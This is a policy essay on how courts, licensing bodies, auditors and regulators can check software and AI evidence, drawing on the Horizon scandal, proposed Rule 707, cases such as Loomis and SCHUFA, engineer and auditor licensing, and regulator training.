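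The facts came out in a civil case brought by 555 claimants, mostly sub-postmasters, who eventually obtained Fujitsu's records of known errors. In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's, and Parliament overturned hundreds more by statute in 2024.

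### Whether the old rule would have helped

The presumption made the prosecutions easier, but it was not their only cause. The Ministry of Justice blames "deliberate failures to properly interrogate and disclose evidence". That explanation fits Misra's trial, where the prosecution did call a witness to vouch for Horizon, although the ministry has a reason to favour it because it is reluctant to change the rule.

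Section 69 was also a weak safeguard while it lasted. In 1993 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, accepted a store detective's word that a shop's computerised tills were working. The section was still in force during the 1990s, when the Post Office prosecuted people using figures from Capture, an earlier accounting program that was also faulty. Lord Beamish, another campaigner, told peers in March 2026 that there were fewer than 30 Capture cases, and that the first was going to the Court of Appeal and the Post Office was opposing it (Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026)). If section 69 had survived, Fujitsu would probably have signed any statement the Post Office needed.

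A better rule would make the owner hand over its records. Paul Marshall, a barrister who had acted for convicted sub-postmasters, proposed one with eight co-authors from law and computing in *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2021). Their test has two stages:

1. The party relying on the computer shows that its owner manages it responsibly, by disclosing the log of known bugs, the record of changes to the program, and any security standards and audits.
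2. If those records are missing, or they disclose a bug that could have affected the evidence, that party must prove that the evidence is still reliable.

At Misra's trial, the first stage should have revealed the bug that corrupted balances. The Post Office would then have had to prove that the bug had not affected her branch. Unlike Misra, it had the data needed to check.

The test has two weaknesses. An owner that never looks for bugs may have a clean log, so a court should also ask how many complaints the owner received and what it did about them. A prosecutor may also fail to disclose evidence, as the Post Office did when it broke its existing duty to disclose evidence that might help the defence. A new duty would work better if courts routinely excluded the computer evidence when a prosecutor failed to comply.

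### The government's objection

In February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would have restored section 69 (Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*). The justice minister, Baroness Levitt, accepted that defendants find it extremely difficult to prove that a computer has failed. But she said the amendment could "bring the criminal courts to a standstill" because it covered text messages, emails, medical records and printouts from the vehicle licensing agency (Westminster Brief's *Victims and Courts Bill*).

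In its call for evidence, which ran from January to April 2025, the Ministry of Justice had suggested that the rule could be limited to evidence generated by software, such as Horizon's balances or the results of a fraud-detection program. It would then exclude evidence that a device merely captures or records, such as messages and photographs.

The distinction is sensible, but the ministry puts some of its examples on the wrong side. It would exclude breathalyser readouts, although the device calculates the result, and reports on the contents of a mobile phone, although software has to find and interpret the data. The breathalyser, at least, must be an approved model. A message may also raise both kinds of question if nobody disputes its words but the case depends on a time that software calculated. Applying the rule to the particular fact in dispute would be more accurate.

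The two-stage test also addresses much of the concern about delay. A company whose records appear in thousands of cases could prepare its bug log and audit reports once, update them each month and give the same file to every court. Nobody would need to open the file for undisputed evidence, such as a text message that both sides accept.

Lord Arbuthnot replied to the government with foreign examples from a letter the minister had sent him. France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process for authentication. He said none of these countries' criminal courts had stopped functioning (Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Debates between Lord Arbuthnot of Edrom and Baroness Chakrabarti* (2026)). India supports his argument less well than he implied. JSA (2026), an Indian law firm, describes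 a challenge by the Pune Bar Association to the certificate that must accompany electronic records. One high court had ruled that only a government-approved examiner could complete part of the certificate, and the association complained that very few such examiners exist. A British rule that required an expert for every record could cause the same shortage, but the two-stage test requires an expert only when the disclosed records raise a doubt.

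PROBabLE Futures, a group of academics who study AI in criminal justice, consider both section 69 and the presumption outdated. They are concerned about software that deals in probabilities, such as face-matching programs. Such a program can work exactly as designed and still pick the wrong person, so a court that asks only whether the computer was "operating properly" will miss the error. The court also needs to know the program's error rate for images like the one in the case.

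### Where English reform stands

The presumption remained in place after the 2026 debates. Chakrabarti withdrew the February amendment and proposed a narrower one in March. By then Levitt had met supporters of the change, including Arbuthnot, who got the impression that she would deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases. Baroness Kidron, another supporter, called this a "quick fix" and asked how defendants could make their case without proper access to the system that had produced the evidence.

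The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the rules, discussed a draft on 1 May 2026. Its *Minutes* (2026) record that members considered the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer was working. They approved the draft, with adjustments, for ministers to discuss with the peers who had taken part in the debates. The committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) describes the draft's purpose as encouraging compliance with conditions already in statute.

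Those conditions come from the Criminal Justice Act 2003 and mainly concern what people put into a computer. For example, if a computer's statement depends on information that a person supplied, the party relying on the statement must prove that the information was accurate. Better compliance would help if a clerk had typed the wrong sum, but it would have done little for Misra, because the fault was in the program. The Act also expressly preserves the presumption that a mechanical device has been properly set.

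The next set of rules, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), did not include the draft and left the part on hearsay unchanged. Most of these rules took effect on 5 October. Procedure rules may be the wrong way to make this change anyway. At its June meeting, the committee agreed that its rules could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law, which judges develop through their decisions. The presumption is also common law, so abolishing it probably requires an Act of Parliament or a ruling by a senior court.

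### The proposed American rule

American federal courts test human experts quite strictly. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party calling an expert must show that the testimony will probably help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. But the rule does not clearly apply when a police officer with no technical knowledge runs a face-matching program and reports its answer, even though the jury is hearing what amounts to an expert opinion.

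Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules published a version for comment in August 2025. That version applied Rule 702's requirements to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert if those requirements would have applied to the same evidence from a human witness. It exempted the output of simple scientific instruments.

Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee, summarised the response in a report to its parent body (Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). Some commentators thought there was no problem to solve yet. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association disagreed, saying that courts already receive AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Most commentators found the term "machine-generated" too broad. Commentators also disagreed about whether AI evidence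 should ever be admissible without an expert to explain it.

Another concern was that the rule would encourage lawyers to do without experts. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this", as quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. She is right that the rule would add a hurdle, but it could still make a wary judge more willing to accept evidence presented without an expert.

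At its meeting on 7 May 2026, the committee preferred a stricter draft. The party offering the evidence would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it, and would have to give the other side reasonable notice. In exceptional circumstances the court could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The accompanying note tells judges to consider:

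- whether the training data represent the people involved in the case
- whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances
- what records the system keeps, and whether someone can reproduce its output
- whether independent evaluators and the opposing party have had access to it
- whether the opposing party has received enough information about how it works.

If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the evidence, unless an expert can describe how the system was trained and cite studies showing a low error rate. This is a fair standard for software that learns from data, but the studies have to cover cases like the one in court. A face-matching program with a 0.1% error rate on passport photographs may do far worse on dim footage from a shop's ceiling camera.

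The committee did not advance the rule because the changes were large enough to require new public comment, and members first wanted technology experts to examine the draft at their autumn meeting. Furman's report to the parent committee's June meeting therefore recommended no action. Members also planned to discuss in the autumn whether the country needs the rule at all. The committee is keeping a separate draft on deepfakes in reserve, partly because only 15 judges in a survey said they had dealt with the issue.

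The redraft may also fail to cover cases like Horizon. It replaces "machine-generated evidence" with "artificial intelligence", defined as a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. An accounting program that adds up a branch's transactions arguably does none of these, so the rule might not apply to the balance it produces. Roth's suggested term, "computer-generated conclusions", would describe such a balance better.

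### Reviewing a decision that software made

A court that reviews an automated decision usually asks whether the organisation had the legal power to decide, followed a fair procedure and gave adequate reasons, rather than making the decision again. Secrecy can prevent the court from judging whether the procedure was fair and the reasons adequate, and American courts have differed on how much secrecy they will tolerate.

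Houston's school district scored teachers with a program from the software company SAS that compared their pupils' test results with predicted results. The district used low scores as grounds for ending teachers' contracts, but it did not check the scores, and SAS treated its formulas and code as trade secrets. The district also would not promptly correct a mistake in one teacher's score, because recalculating it could change every other teacher's score.

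The teachers sued, and in 2017 a federal judge allowed their claim about unfair procedure to go to trial. The district had conceded that nobody could independently verify a score, so a teacher facing dismissal could not find out whether it contained an error. The judge rejected the teachers' claim that the scores were too inaccurate to use, because the constitutional test is lenient and allows a public body to rely on an imperfect measure. The ruling let SAS keep its secrets, but it meant the district might have to stop basing dismissals on SAS's scores. The district settled that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify.

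In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's supreme court accepted more secrecy. Before sentencing Eric Loomis, the judge received a report from COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending, which rated him as high risk. The developer would not disclose how the program weighted its factors. The supreme court considered it sufficient that Loomis could check his questionnaire answers and criminal record for mistakes, because the score was not the deciding factor in his sentence. The sentencing judge had said the sentence would have been the same without it.

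The supreme court did order that future reports warn judges that the method is secret, that the score describes groups and not individuals, and that some studies had raised concerns about race. But if the warnings don't include an error rate, judges can't tell how much to discount the score. An appeal court also can't easily check a judge's statement that a score made no difference.

Courts can protect a trade secret without denying access to it. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeal court let a murder defendant's experts examine the code of TrueAllele, a program that interprets mixed DNA samples, under an order to keep it confidential. The developer had said reading all 170,000 lines would take eight and a half years. That is a good reason to give experts a working copy to test as well, like the one an inspector would use. With such a copy, Houston's teachers could have recalculated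 their scores.

A judge can sometimes decide a claim about a program without examining how the program works. Families of Medicare patients have sued the insurer UnitedHealth, alleging that it cut off nursing-home care based on a program's prediction of how long each patient would need it. In 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims but let the families argue breach of contract, because the insurer's documents had promised that clinical staff would make such decisions. The families still have to prove their allegations, but to settle that claim the court only has to determine who made the decisions, not whether the predictions were accurate.

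### Finding the decision and getting reasons

Software can divide a decision into steps so that no single step looks like the decision. An Australian taxpayer relied on a computer-generated letter that appeared to waive the interest on a tax debt. In 2018, the Federal Court ruled in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* that the letter was not a decision because no official had reached a conclusion, so the tax office could demand the interest. Under that reasoning, people can rely on or challenge fewer decisions as an agency automates more of its work.

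The EU Court of Justice took the opposite approach in December 2023. European data protection law generally forbids decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, mostly with safeguards such as the right to have a person intervene. A German bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the duty to explain the score would have fallen on the bank, which could not explain it, rather than on SCHUFA, which could.

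In February 2025 the court decided what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to know, in a form she could understand, the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough. Dun & Bradstreet could instead explain how a different figure in her data would have changed the result.

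If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the protected information to the court or the data protection authority, which then decides how much the customer may see. This is better than Wisconsin's approach because at least one independent person examines the information. That person needs to understand it, so the ruling will help little in a court with no technical adviser.

Neither European ruling settled whether a score was accurate, because the EU court interprets the law and leaves the facts to national courts.

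| Case | What the court could examine | What it could not, or did not, examine |
|---|---|---|
| Houston teachers (2017) | Whether teachers had a fair way to check and correct a score | The formulas and code |
| *Loomis* (2016) | The defendant's answers, and published studies of the program | How the program weighted each factor |
| SCHUFA (2023) | How heavily the lender relied on the score | Whether the score was right |
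| Dun & Bradstreet Austria (2025) | What the company had to explain, and to whom | Whether the credit check was right |
| UnitedHealth (2025 ruling) | Whether the insurer may have broken its promise about who would decide | Whether the program's predictions were accurate |

A national judge could go further by asking the company to run the software again with one fact changed. Suppose a customer who was refused credit has moved house three times in two years. If the software approves the same application with only one move, the customer knows what to dispute. This result shows only that the software treats moving as a risk, so the judge can then ask for evidence that people who move often are less likely to repay.

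### Questions for a disputed shortfall

Suppose a chain of convenience shops prosecutes one of its managers for theft. The chain's accounting program calculates that the branch should hold £31,000, but an auditor counts only £22,000. The manager denies taking the missing £9,000. A judge could ask the following questions, starting with the easiest to answer.

| Question | Answer in this case |
|---|---|
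| What does the record prove by itself? | What the program expected the branch to hold. It does not show that anyone took money. |
| Did the software store this figure or calculate it? | It calculated the figure from hundreds of transactions, so one bad entry could make it wrong. |
| What evidence is there from outside the software? | The security firm's paper receipts show one cash delivery of £9,000 that week. The manager's bank accounts show no unexplained money. |
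| Which faults did the owner and supplier know about, and who else complained? | The supplier's log describes duplicate entries after a lost connection. Eleven other branches had reported unexplained shortfalls. |
| Who could change the record, and would a change leave a trace? | The supplier's engineers could, and the program did not log what they did. |
| Has anyone independent tested the software in these conditions? | No. The supplier had tested deliveries only with a working connection. |
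| Can the defence's expert rebuild the figure from the original entries, using the same version? | Yes. The program recorded the £9,000 delivery twice, 40 seconds apart, after the connection failed. |

Without the duplicate, the program's expected figure would have been £22,000, which is what the auditor counted. The judge should stop the case, and the chain should search every branch's records for deliveries entered twice.

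If the chain had deleted the original entries, the expert could not have rebuilt the figure. The judge should not let the chain benefit from the deletion, and could exclude the balance or tell the jury that nobody had been able to check it. If the expert had found that the £31,000 was correct, the prosecution would still have had to prove that the manager took the money, since a colleague could have stolen it or a customer could have received too much change.

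The program might also have suspended the manager automatically as soon as the shortfall appeared. A court reviewing the suspension would ask whether anyone at the chain had considered it before it took effect, what reasons the manager received, and whether the manager could see the entries in time to dispute them. The chain could have acted unlawfully on those points even if the £9,000 really was missing.

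## Licensing the engineers and auditors who build and check the software

The Fujitsu staff who discussed a bug that corrupted account balances shortly before Seema Misra's trial needed no licence to work on Horizon, so no professional body could stop them from working on it afterwards. A doctor who hid a comparable danger could lose the right to practise. Structural engineers and some of the people who write trading programs could also lose the right to do their work.

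### The engineer's seal

State boards license professional engineers in the United States. A candidate usually needs an accredited degree, an exam in engineering fundamentals, about four years of supervised experience and a second exam in one discipline. Once licensed, engineers can put a personal seal on the plans for a bridge or building to certify that they prepared the plans or supervised the work. Building departments generally reject unsealed plans for large structures, so an engineer who refuses to seal them can hold up the project.

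In 1981 two walkways collapsed in a Kansas City hotel and killed 114 people. A change in how the walkways hung had doubled the load on one set of connections, and the engineers had approved the drawings without checking the change. Missouri revoked the licences of the two responsible engineers and withdrew their firm's authority to practise. The engineer whose seal was on the plans had argued that the steel fabricator was responsible for the connections, but the courts upheld the revocation.

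Most states exempt engineers from licensing if they design products for the manufacturer that employs them. Most people who design cars, aircraft and medical devices therefore work without a licence, as do nearly all software developers.

### Registering the designers of trading algorithms

Securities regulation goes further by requiring some people who design software to register. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that polices American brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Since 30 January 2017, the person primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithm that trades shares and some related securities has had to register with FINRA as a securities trader. So has anyone who supervises that work from day to day. Before then, FINRA registered traders but not people who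 only designed trading programs, as the SEC noted when it considered the change. The requirement, now in FINRA's *1220. Registration Categories*, covers programs that generate orders or decide how to split them up, but not programs that only recommend investments.

FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 16-21* gives the example of a head trader who designs a strategy and a lead developer who directs the programmers. Both must register, but the junior programmers don't have to. At least one registered person, or several together, should understand both the strategy and the code well enough to judge whether the program will obey the law. If the firm buys a finished algorithm, the supplier's designers don't have to register, but the employee who monitors it does. The firm is responsible for the algorithm's trades in every case.

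Candidates take a general exam on the securities industry and a specialised one, the Series 57. According to FINRA's *Series 57*, the specialised exam has 50 questions, 41 on trading and nine on records, trade reporting and settlement. A developer who passes knows what a trading program must not do, but may still be bad at writing or testing one. FINRA wanted only "a basic level of familiarity with the regulatory obligations of the firm".

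In mid-2026 FINRA shortened the waiting periods for retaking its examinations. Candidates now wait 15 days instead of 30 after each of their first two failures, and 60 days instead of 180 after a third failure within two years. The SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of a Proposed Rule Change* (2026) explains that the popular examinations now draw on thousands of questions and each candidate sees only a few, so memorising questions from an earlier attempt helps less.

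Registration does not cover everyone whose mistakes can cause large losses. On 1 August 2012 a technician at Knight Capital, a large trading firm, failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. Old code on that server sent out millions of unwanted orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. FINRA's registration rule would cover the designer of such a program, but not someone who only installs it and tests its connections. The SEC fined Knight $12 million for inadequate controls, including having no second person check the installation. A duty on the firm was the right remedy, because any competent technician could have made the mistake.

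### The American attempt to license software engineers

Texas became the first state to license software engineers after its engineering board recognised the discipline in 1998. No national examination in the subject existed, so early applicants qualified mainly through long experience.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest society of computing professionals, came out against licensing software engineers in 1999. It thought too little was known about building reliable software for a licence to assure anyone that an engineer's program was safe, though the public might trust the licence anyway. It also thought the engineering examinations were a poor fit, since the first one tested subjects such as thermodynamics that most programmers never use. In 2000 the ACM pulled out of a joint effort with the IEEE Computer Society to define the profession's core knowledge, because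 it thought the work had become too closely tied to licensing.

Ten state licensing boards wrote in favour of a national examination in software engineering, according to C+S Engineer's *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering*, and the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES) agreed to develop one. Candidates first sat it in April 2013, according to FBPE's *NCEES ending software engineering discipline exam*. Only 81 people took it in the first five sittings, and NCEES withdrew it after April 2019.

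The council reviews any examination that attracts fewer than 50 first-time candidates in two consecutive sittings. Software engineering had 15 in April 2017, compared with 317 for chemical engineering, according to the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE, 2018). Tim Miller, who ran the council's examinations, told the society that few software graduates were taking even the first examination, and that people had little reason to take the second if state boards did not regulate the field.

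The low turnout is evidence that an optional licence attracts few programmers. It does not show whether licensed engineers would build safer software, because almost nobody needed the licence to do the job.

### What a personal licence can and can't do

Suppose a manager wants to release a new version of a program that approves prescription renewals tomorrow, although it approved renewals for three of 300 test patients whom it should have sent to a doctor. If an unlicensed developer objects, the manager can give the task to someone more willing. If the law required a licensed engineer to sign off each release, anyone who replaced the first engineer would also risk their licence by approving it. A personal sanction also still applies when an engineer changes jobs, whereas if only the company loses its authorisation, it can close and an engineer who hid test results can join its successor.

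The ACM's objection about immature knowledge is now weaker for conventional code, because aviation has workable standards for checking it, but it is still strong for learned software. A structural engineer can look up the load a floor must carry in a building code, but no equivalent code specifies how many test cases a language model must pass before it may renew a blood thinner. Without an accepted standard, a licensing board would have to punish licensees in hindsight for bad outcomes or not discipline anyone.

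Licensing would also shut out capable people. Many good programmers have no engineering degree, and requiring one would raise the cost of software and protect those already in the profession. An examination open to anyone would reduce the problem.

Licensing is harder to apply to large teams. An engineer at a medical software company can't inspect how another company trained the language model underneath the product, so an engineer who signed for the whole system would be certifying things they don't know. The signer could also become a scapegoat. After the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, prosecutors charged only the safety driver. Lawmakers can limit both problems by having the engineer certify narrower claims, such as that the new version passed the agreed tests and that the report of its failures is complete.

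In Britain, anyone may work as a software engineer. Since the Horizon scandal, the British Computer Society (BCS), which awards voluntary chartered status to computing professionals, has called for courts to stop presuming that computers are reliable. It also wants people in high-stakes technology jobs, especially those working with AI, to be registered professionals who meet independent standards of competence and ethics. In 2024 it also called for well-supported ways for staff to raise concerns.

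The BCS, which has proposed compulsory registration, runs a professional register and would benefit from the change. Compulsory registration would have given Fujitsu's engineers a stronger reason to speak up about the bug. But licensed solicitors took part in the Post Office's prosecutions, and their professional duties didn't prevent the failures of disclosure. Registration would need an outside body that staff could report to and that would investigate their reports.

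### What financial auditors have that AI auditors lack

Companies usually pay the auditors who check their work, which creates a conflict of interest. The United States has tried for decades to manage this conflict, and tightened its rules in 2002 after the collapse of Enron, an energy company whose auditor had approved misleading accounts.

The six companies in the White House's AI accord have also promised to use outside auditors. Avani Desai, whose firm Schellman sells AI audits, points out that the accord does not specify who may conduct the audits, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*).

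| | Auditor of a listed American company's accounts | AI auditor under the accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who may do the work | A registered accounting firm, with licensed accountants in charge | Anyone the company chooses |
| Independence | No shares in the client and no building its accounting systems; a new lead partner after five years | No definition |
| Standards | Published rules for preparing accounts and for auditing them | No common audit standard |
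| Checks on the auditor | An oversight board inspects the firm's work and can fine or bar it | No equivalent inspector |
| Liability | Investors can sue under securities law over some misleading audit opinions | Whatever the contract and general law provide |

Desai gives the example of a firm that helps design a company's safety controls and then issues a favourable report on them. Financial auditors generally may not audit accounting systems they designed. Desai also warns that customers may read a report with a narrow scope as an endorsement of the whole system. Another commercial auditor asked for rules in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), arguing that a credible market "protects auditors who do the work properly from being undercut". Both writers would gain from rules that kept cheaper competitors out, but their complaint is sound, because companies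 have an obvious reason to prefer a lenient auditor to a strict one.

An experiment in Gujarat, India, shows how much the way auditors are paid can matter. Factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just under the legal limit. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned some factories to a different system, in which the auditor was chosen by lottery, received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone might repeat the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution. An AI audit requires more judgment than a pollution reading and costs more to repeat, but a regulator could still choose the auditor and collect the fee.

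### The White House deadline

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the accord in September 2026. It is voluntary. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reported that it was called "morally binding" and that federal legislation could follow. On 3 December the companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force. By 31 December 2026, each is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) noted that the auditors have no deadline for finishing any of their work.

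The January standards are for the companies' internal controls, not for the auditors. The White House calls them "minimum internal standards for internal controls", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies may therefore hire their auditors a month before they have settled the standards for the controls. An auditor hired then can report whether a company follows its own rules, but also needs permission to say that the rules are too weak.

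A hospital or a benefits agency will also learn fairly little from these audits, which cover how the companies control their models, including whether a model gets into computer systems in unexpected ways. A clinic that loosens a warning in its prescription program can cause harm even if the model's developer passes its audit.

### What the existing credentials test

In 2025, ISACA, an international association of technology auditors, launched the Advanced in AI Audit credential. Candidates must already hold a recognised qualification in auditing or accounting. The multiple-choice examination covers AI governance and risk, the operation of AI systems, and audit techniques. It reasonably tests whether an experienced auditor knows what evidence to ask for, but it can't show whether they would find a real fault. People can also call themselves AI auditors without the credential.

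Other schemes certify the company or product. The professional body for American accountants and AIUC, an organisation that certifies AI agents, now offer a joint service. Desai describes it as combining a standard review of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its agents. The quarterly tests are an improvement for software that changes often, but the assessors still need to be competent and independent.

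Since 2023, employers in New York City have needed a yearly bias audit before they can use certain hiring software. The auditor must be independent, and so may not have helped to develop or use the program, or have a financial interest in the employer or supplier. But the law doesn't require the auditor to hold a licence or pass an examination. The audit mainly compares selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity, so a program that picked applicants at random could pass.

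A practical examination would help. An examiner could give each candidate a working program with ten planted faults, such as a missing drug interaction or an overwritten log, and two days to find them. The candidate would then write a report and defend it to someone playing an impatient client. This would cost more than a multiple-choice paper, and the examiners would have to keep replacing the faults.

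### When a personal licence adds something

A firm's licence already provides someone to sue and someone to shut down. A personal licence is worth the extra trouble if:

- one person can realistically know whether the statement they sign is true
- the software can't go into service without that signature
- an accepted standard lets a board tell a bad decision from bad luck
- the person can refuse, and report the refusal to a regulator, without losing their job
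- the firm stays fully liable, so that it gains nothing by blaming the signer.

The program that adjusts doses of the heart drug digoxin could meet these conditions in part. A licensed engineer could certify that the program stops whenever the kidney test is more than three months old, because this is a fixed rule that anyone can test. If the hospital wanted to extend the limit to twelve months, the engineer could refuse to sign until someone showed that the longer limit was safe. The engineer could not honestly certify that a chatbot will always understand what patients tell it about their other medicines. The firm should answer for that part, using evidence from supervised trials.

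Auditors are better candidates for personal licences than most developers. A small team writes an audit report on a defined subject over a few months, and the team's leader can read all the evidence behind the report. Auditors of listed American companies must already disclose the name of the partner in charge. The six companies could likewise disclose who led their first AI audits, and list everything else the auditor's firm has sold them.

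## Staffing and training regulators, boards and judges

Someone at the regulator has to read the audit report and decide whether to believe it, even if the auditor is good. Medical boards, inspectorates and courts mostly recruited their current members for other skills, such as treating patients, examining accounts or knowing the law. Learning the missing skills can take anything from an afternoon to several years.

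### What each overseer must be able to do

A medical board member has to read a validation report, in which a company describes how it tested its software, and ask what would disprove the report's conclusions. Suppose the software agreed with doctors on 480 of 500 prescription renewals. The board member should ask what score would have made the company delay the launch, because if no result would have stopped it, the company was not testing whether the software was safe. The board member should also ask which cases the company left out and how many of the patients took a high-risk drug such as warfarin.

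Most board members are doctors or members of the public who serve part-time, so a long course is unrealistic, but a short one can teach basic statistics. Jenny, Keller and Gigerenzer (2018) gave 169 final-year medical students in Berlin a 90-minute class on interpreting medical statistics, and the median score on a ten-question test rose from 50% to 90%. The study doesn't show how long the students remembered the material, or whether they could have found the weak point in a company's report.

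In May 2026 the Federation of State Medical Boards formed a working group of board representatives and outside experts to draft recommendations or model guidelines for the boards. The group will concentrate on AI that performs clinical functions with little or no direct supervision by a doctor. It will also look at record keeping, patient consent and the standard of care expected of AI tools. The federation announced no timetable. The group's list of tasks does not include training board members, who will still have to judge the answers to any questions the guidelines can help them ask.

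An inspector must be able to design a sample and notice when the software has changed. To detect changes, the inspector can keep 200 private test cases and run them at every visit. If the operator says the version is the same but 15 answers differ, the inspector should rerun those cases to rule out random variation and then ask what changed. This also works when another company hosts the language model and updates it without the operator's knowledge.

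Bank examiners have the most thorough training for comparable work. A new examiner at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation typically spends about four years on courses and supervised examinations before qualifying, though most of that training covers banking. Public auditors in Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK have published a free guide to auditing machine learning, which lists questions to ask and documents to request. There is little evidence on whether the training or the guide makes inspectors better at finding faults in software. A regulator could test this cheaply by giving trained and untrained inspectors the same program with planted faults and comparing how many each group finds.

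A technical specialist must be able to reproduce a company's test, using the same version, cases and scoring rule. Suppose the specialist reruns the test that produced the score of 480 out of 500 and gets 91% instead of 96%. The company may have dropped 27 cases in which the program crashed, since 480 out of 527 is 91%. Dropping them might be defensible if a crash always sends the patient to a doctor, but the company should have disclosed it in the report.

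Examining decision-making software takes time to learn, so regulators usually need to hire people who can already do it and teach them the law and the field. As of February 2026, Germany's federal government could not yet say what qualifications its AI supervisors would have, according to its written answer to parliament, *Zu den Aufsichts- und Kontrollmandaten der Bundesnetzagentur im Bereich der Digitalpolitik* (Bundesregierung, 2026). Their colleagues who oversee online platforms come from law, economics, IT and the social sciences, and can take training courses when they need them.

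### Training judges

A judge has to distinguish how accurate software is in general from how reliable it is in the case before the court. Many judges start with little grounding in statistics. For a 2001 study, Gatowski and colleagues surveyed 400 American state trial judges. Only about 5% showed a clear understanding of error rates or of what it means for a claim to be falsifiable. Both ideas appear in the Supreme Court's guidance on scientific evidence, which most of the judges supported using.

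The Federal Judicial Center, which educates American federal judges, published an introduction to AI for them in 2023. It explains how machine learning works and suggests questions about training data, bias and error. Judges elsewhere may get no such help. UNESCO, the United Nations' education and science agency, surveyed 563 judges, prosecutors, lawyers and other court staff in 96 countries. It found that 44% had used AI tools for work, but only 9% said their organisation had issued guidelines or provided training. Guidance for judges also often concentrates on their own use of chatbots rather than on how to weigh software evidence.

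The best evidence about judicial training comes from courses in economics. Baye and Wright (2011) found that parties were less likely to appeal the antitrust decisions of judges who had taken a basic economics course. The benefit appeared mainly in simpler cases. If training about software works the same way, a short course might prepare a judge for a dispute over a branch's balance but not for one over how a company trained a neural network. In harder cases an American federal judge can appoint an independent expert, though few do.

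Courses can also change judges' views. Between 1976 and 1999, nearly half of federal judges attended a two-week economics programme funded largely by businesses and conservative foundations. Ash, Chen and Naidu found that judges who had attended it ruled against regulators more often and imposed longer prison sentences. A course on AI funded by AI companies might teach the statistics correctly and still leave judges too trusting of the software. Courts should therefore pay for such courses themselves and invite lecturers who have found faults in software as well as people who build it.

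### What UK regulators said in 2022

*Common regulatory capacity for AI* (Aitken, Leslie and colleagues, 2022) reports on interviews with staff at British regulators of different sizes. The government commissioned the study from the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, there was no single list of the country's regulators, so the researchers compiled their own. Their list ranged from the Bank of England to the Farriers Registration Council, which registers people who shoe horses.

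The researchers found gaps in readiness at three levels. Across the system, regulators did not coordinate enough and used different words for the same technology. Within organisations, they had trouble absorbing and using new knowledge, which interviewees largely blamed on weak senior leadership. Individual staff lacked knowledge and skills, and regulators struggled to attract and keep people who had them.

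The study proposed a shared hub that would train regulators' staff, lend them specialists, build common tools and watch for new risks. Membership would be voluntary. The interviewees did not want a single AI regulator for the whole economy. They thought a unit inside government might threaten their independence, so they preferred a neutral research organisation as host. The Alan Turing Institute fits that description, so it had some stake in the recommendation.

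The study appeared a few months before ChatGPT, so its interviews can't show how ready British regulators are now. The interviews still help separate the problems that money can solve from those it can't. A regulator can buy a course for its inspectors, but they won't use what they learn if their managers don't want difficult findings.

### What governments have funded since

In February 2024 the British government set aside £10 million for regulators' AI expertise and admitted that some were "less prepared" than others, according to PublicTechnology's *Ministers commit £10m to boost regulators’ AI expertise* (2024). If 19 regulators shared this small sum equally and a specialist cost £100,000 a year, each could employ about five for one year.

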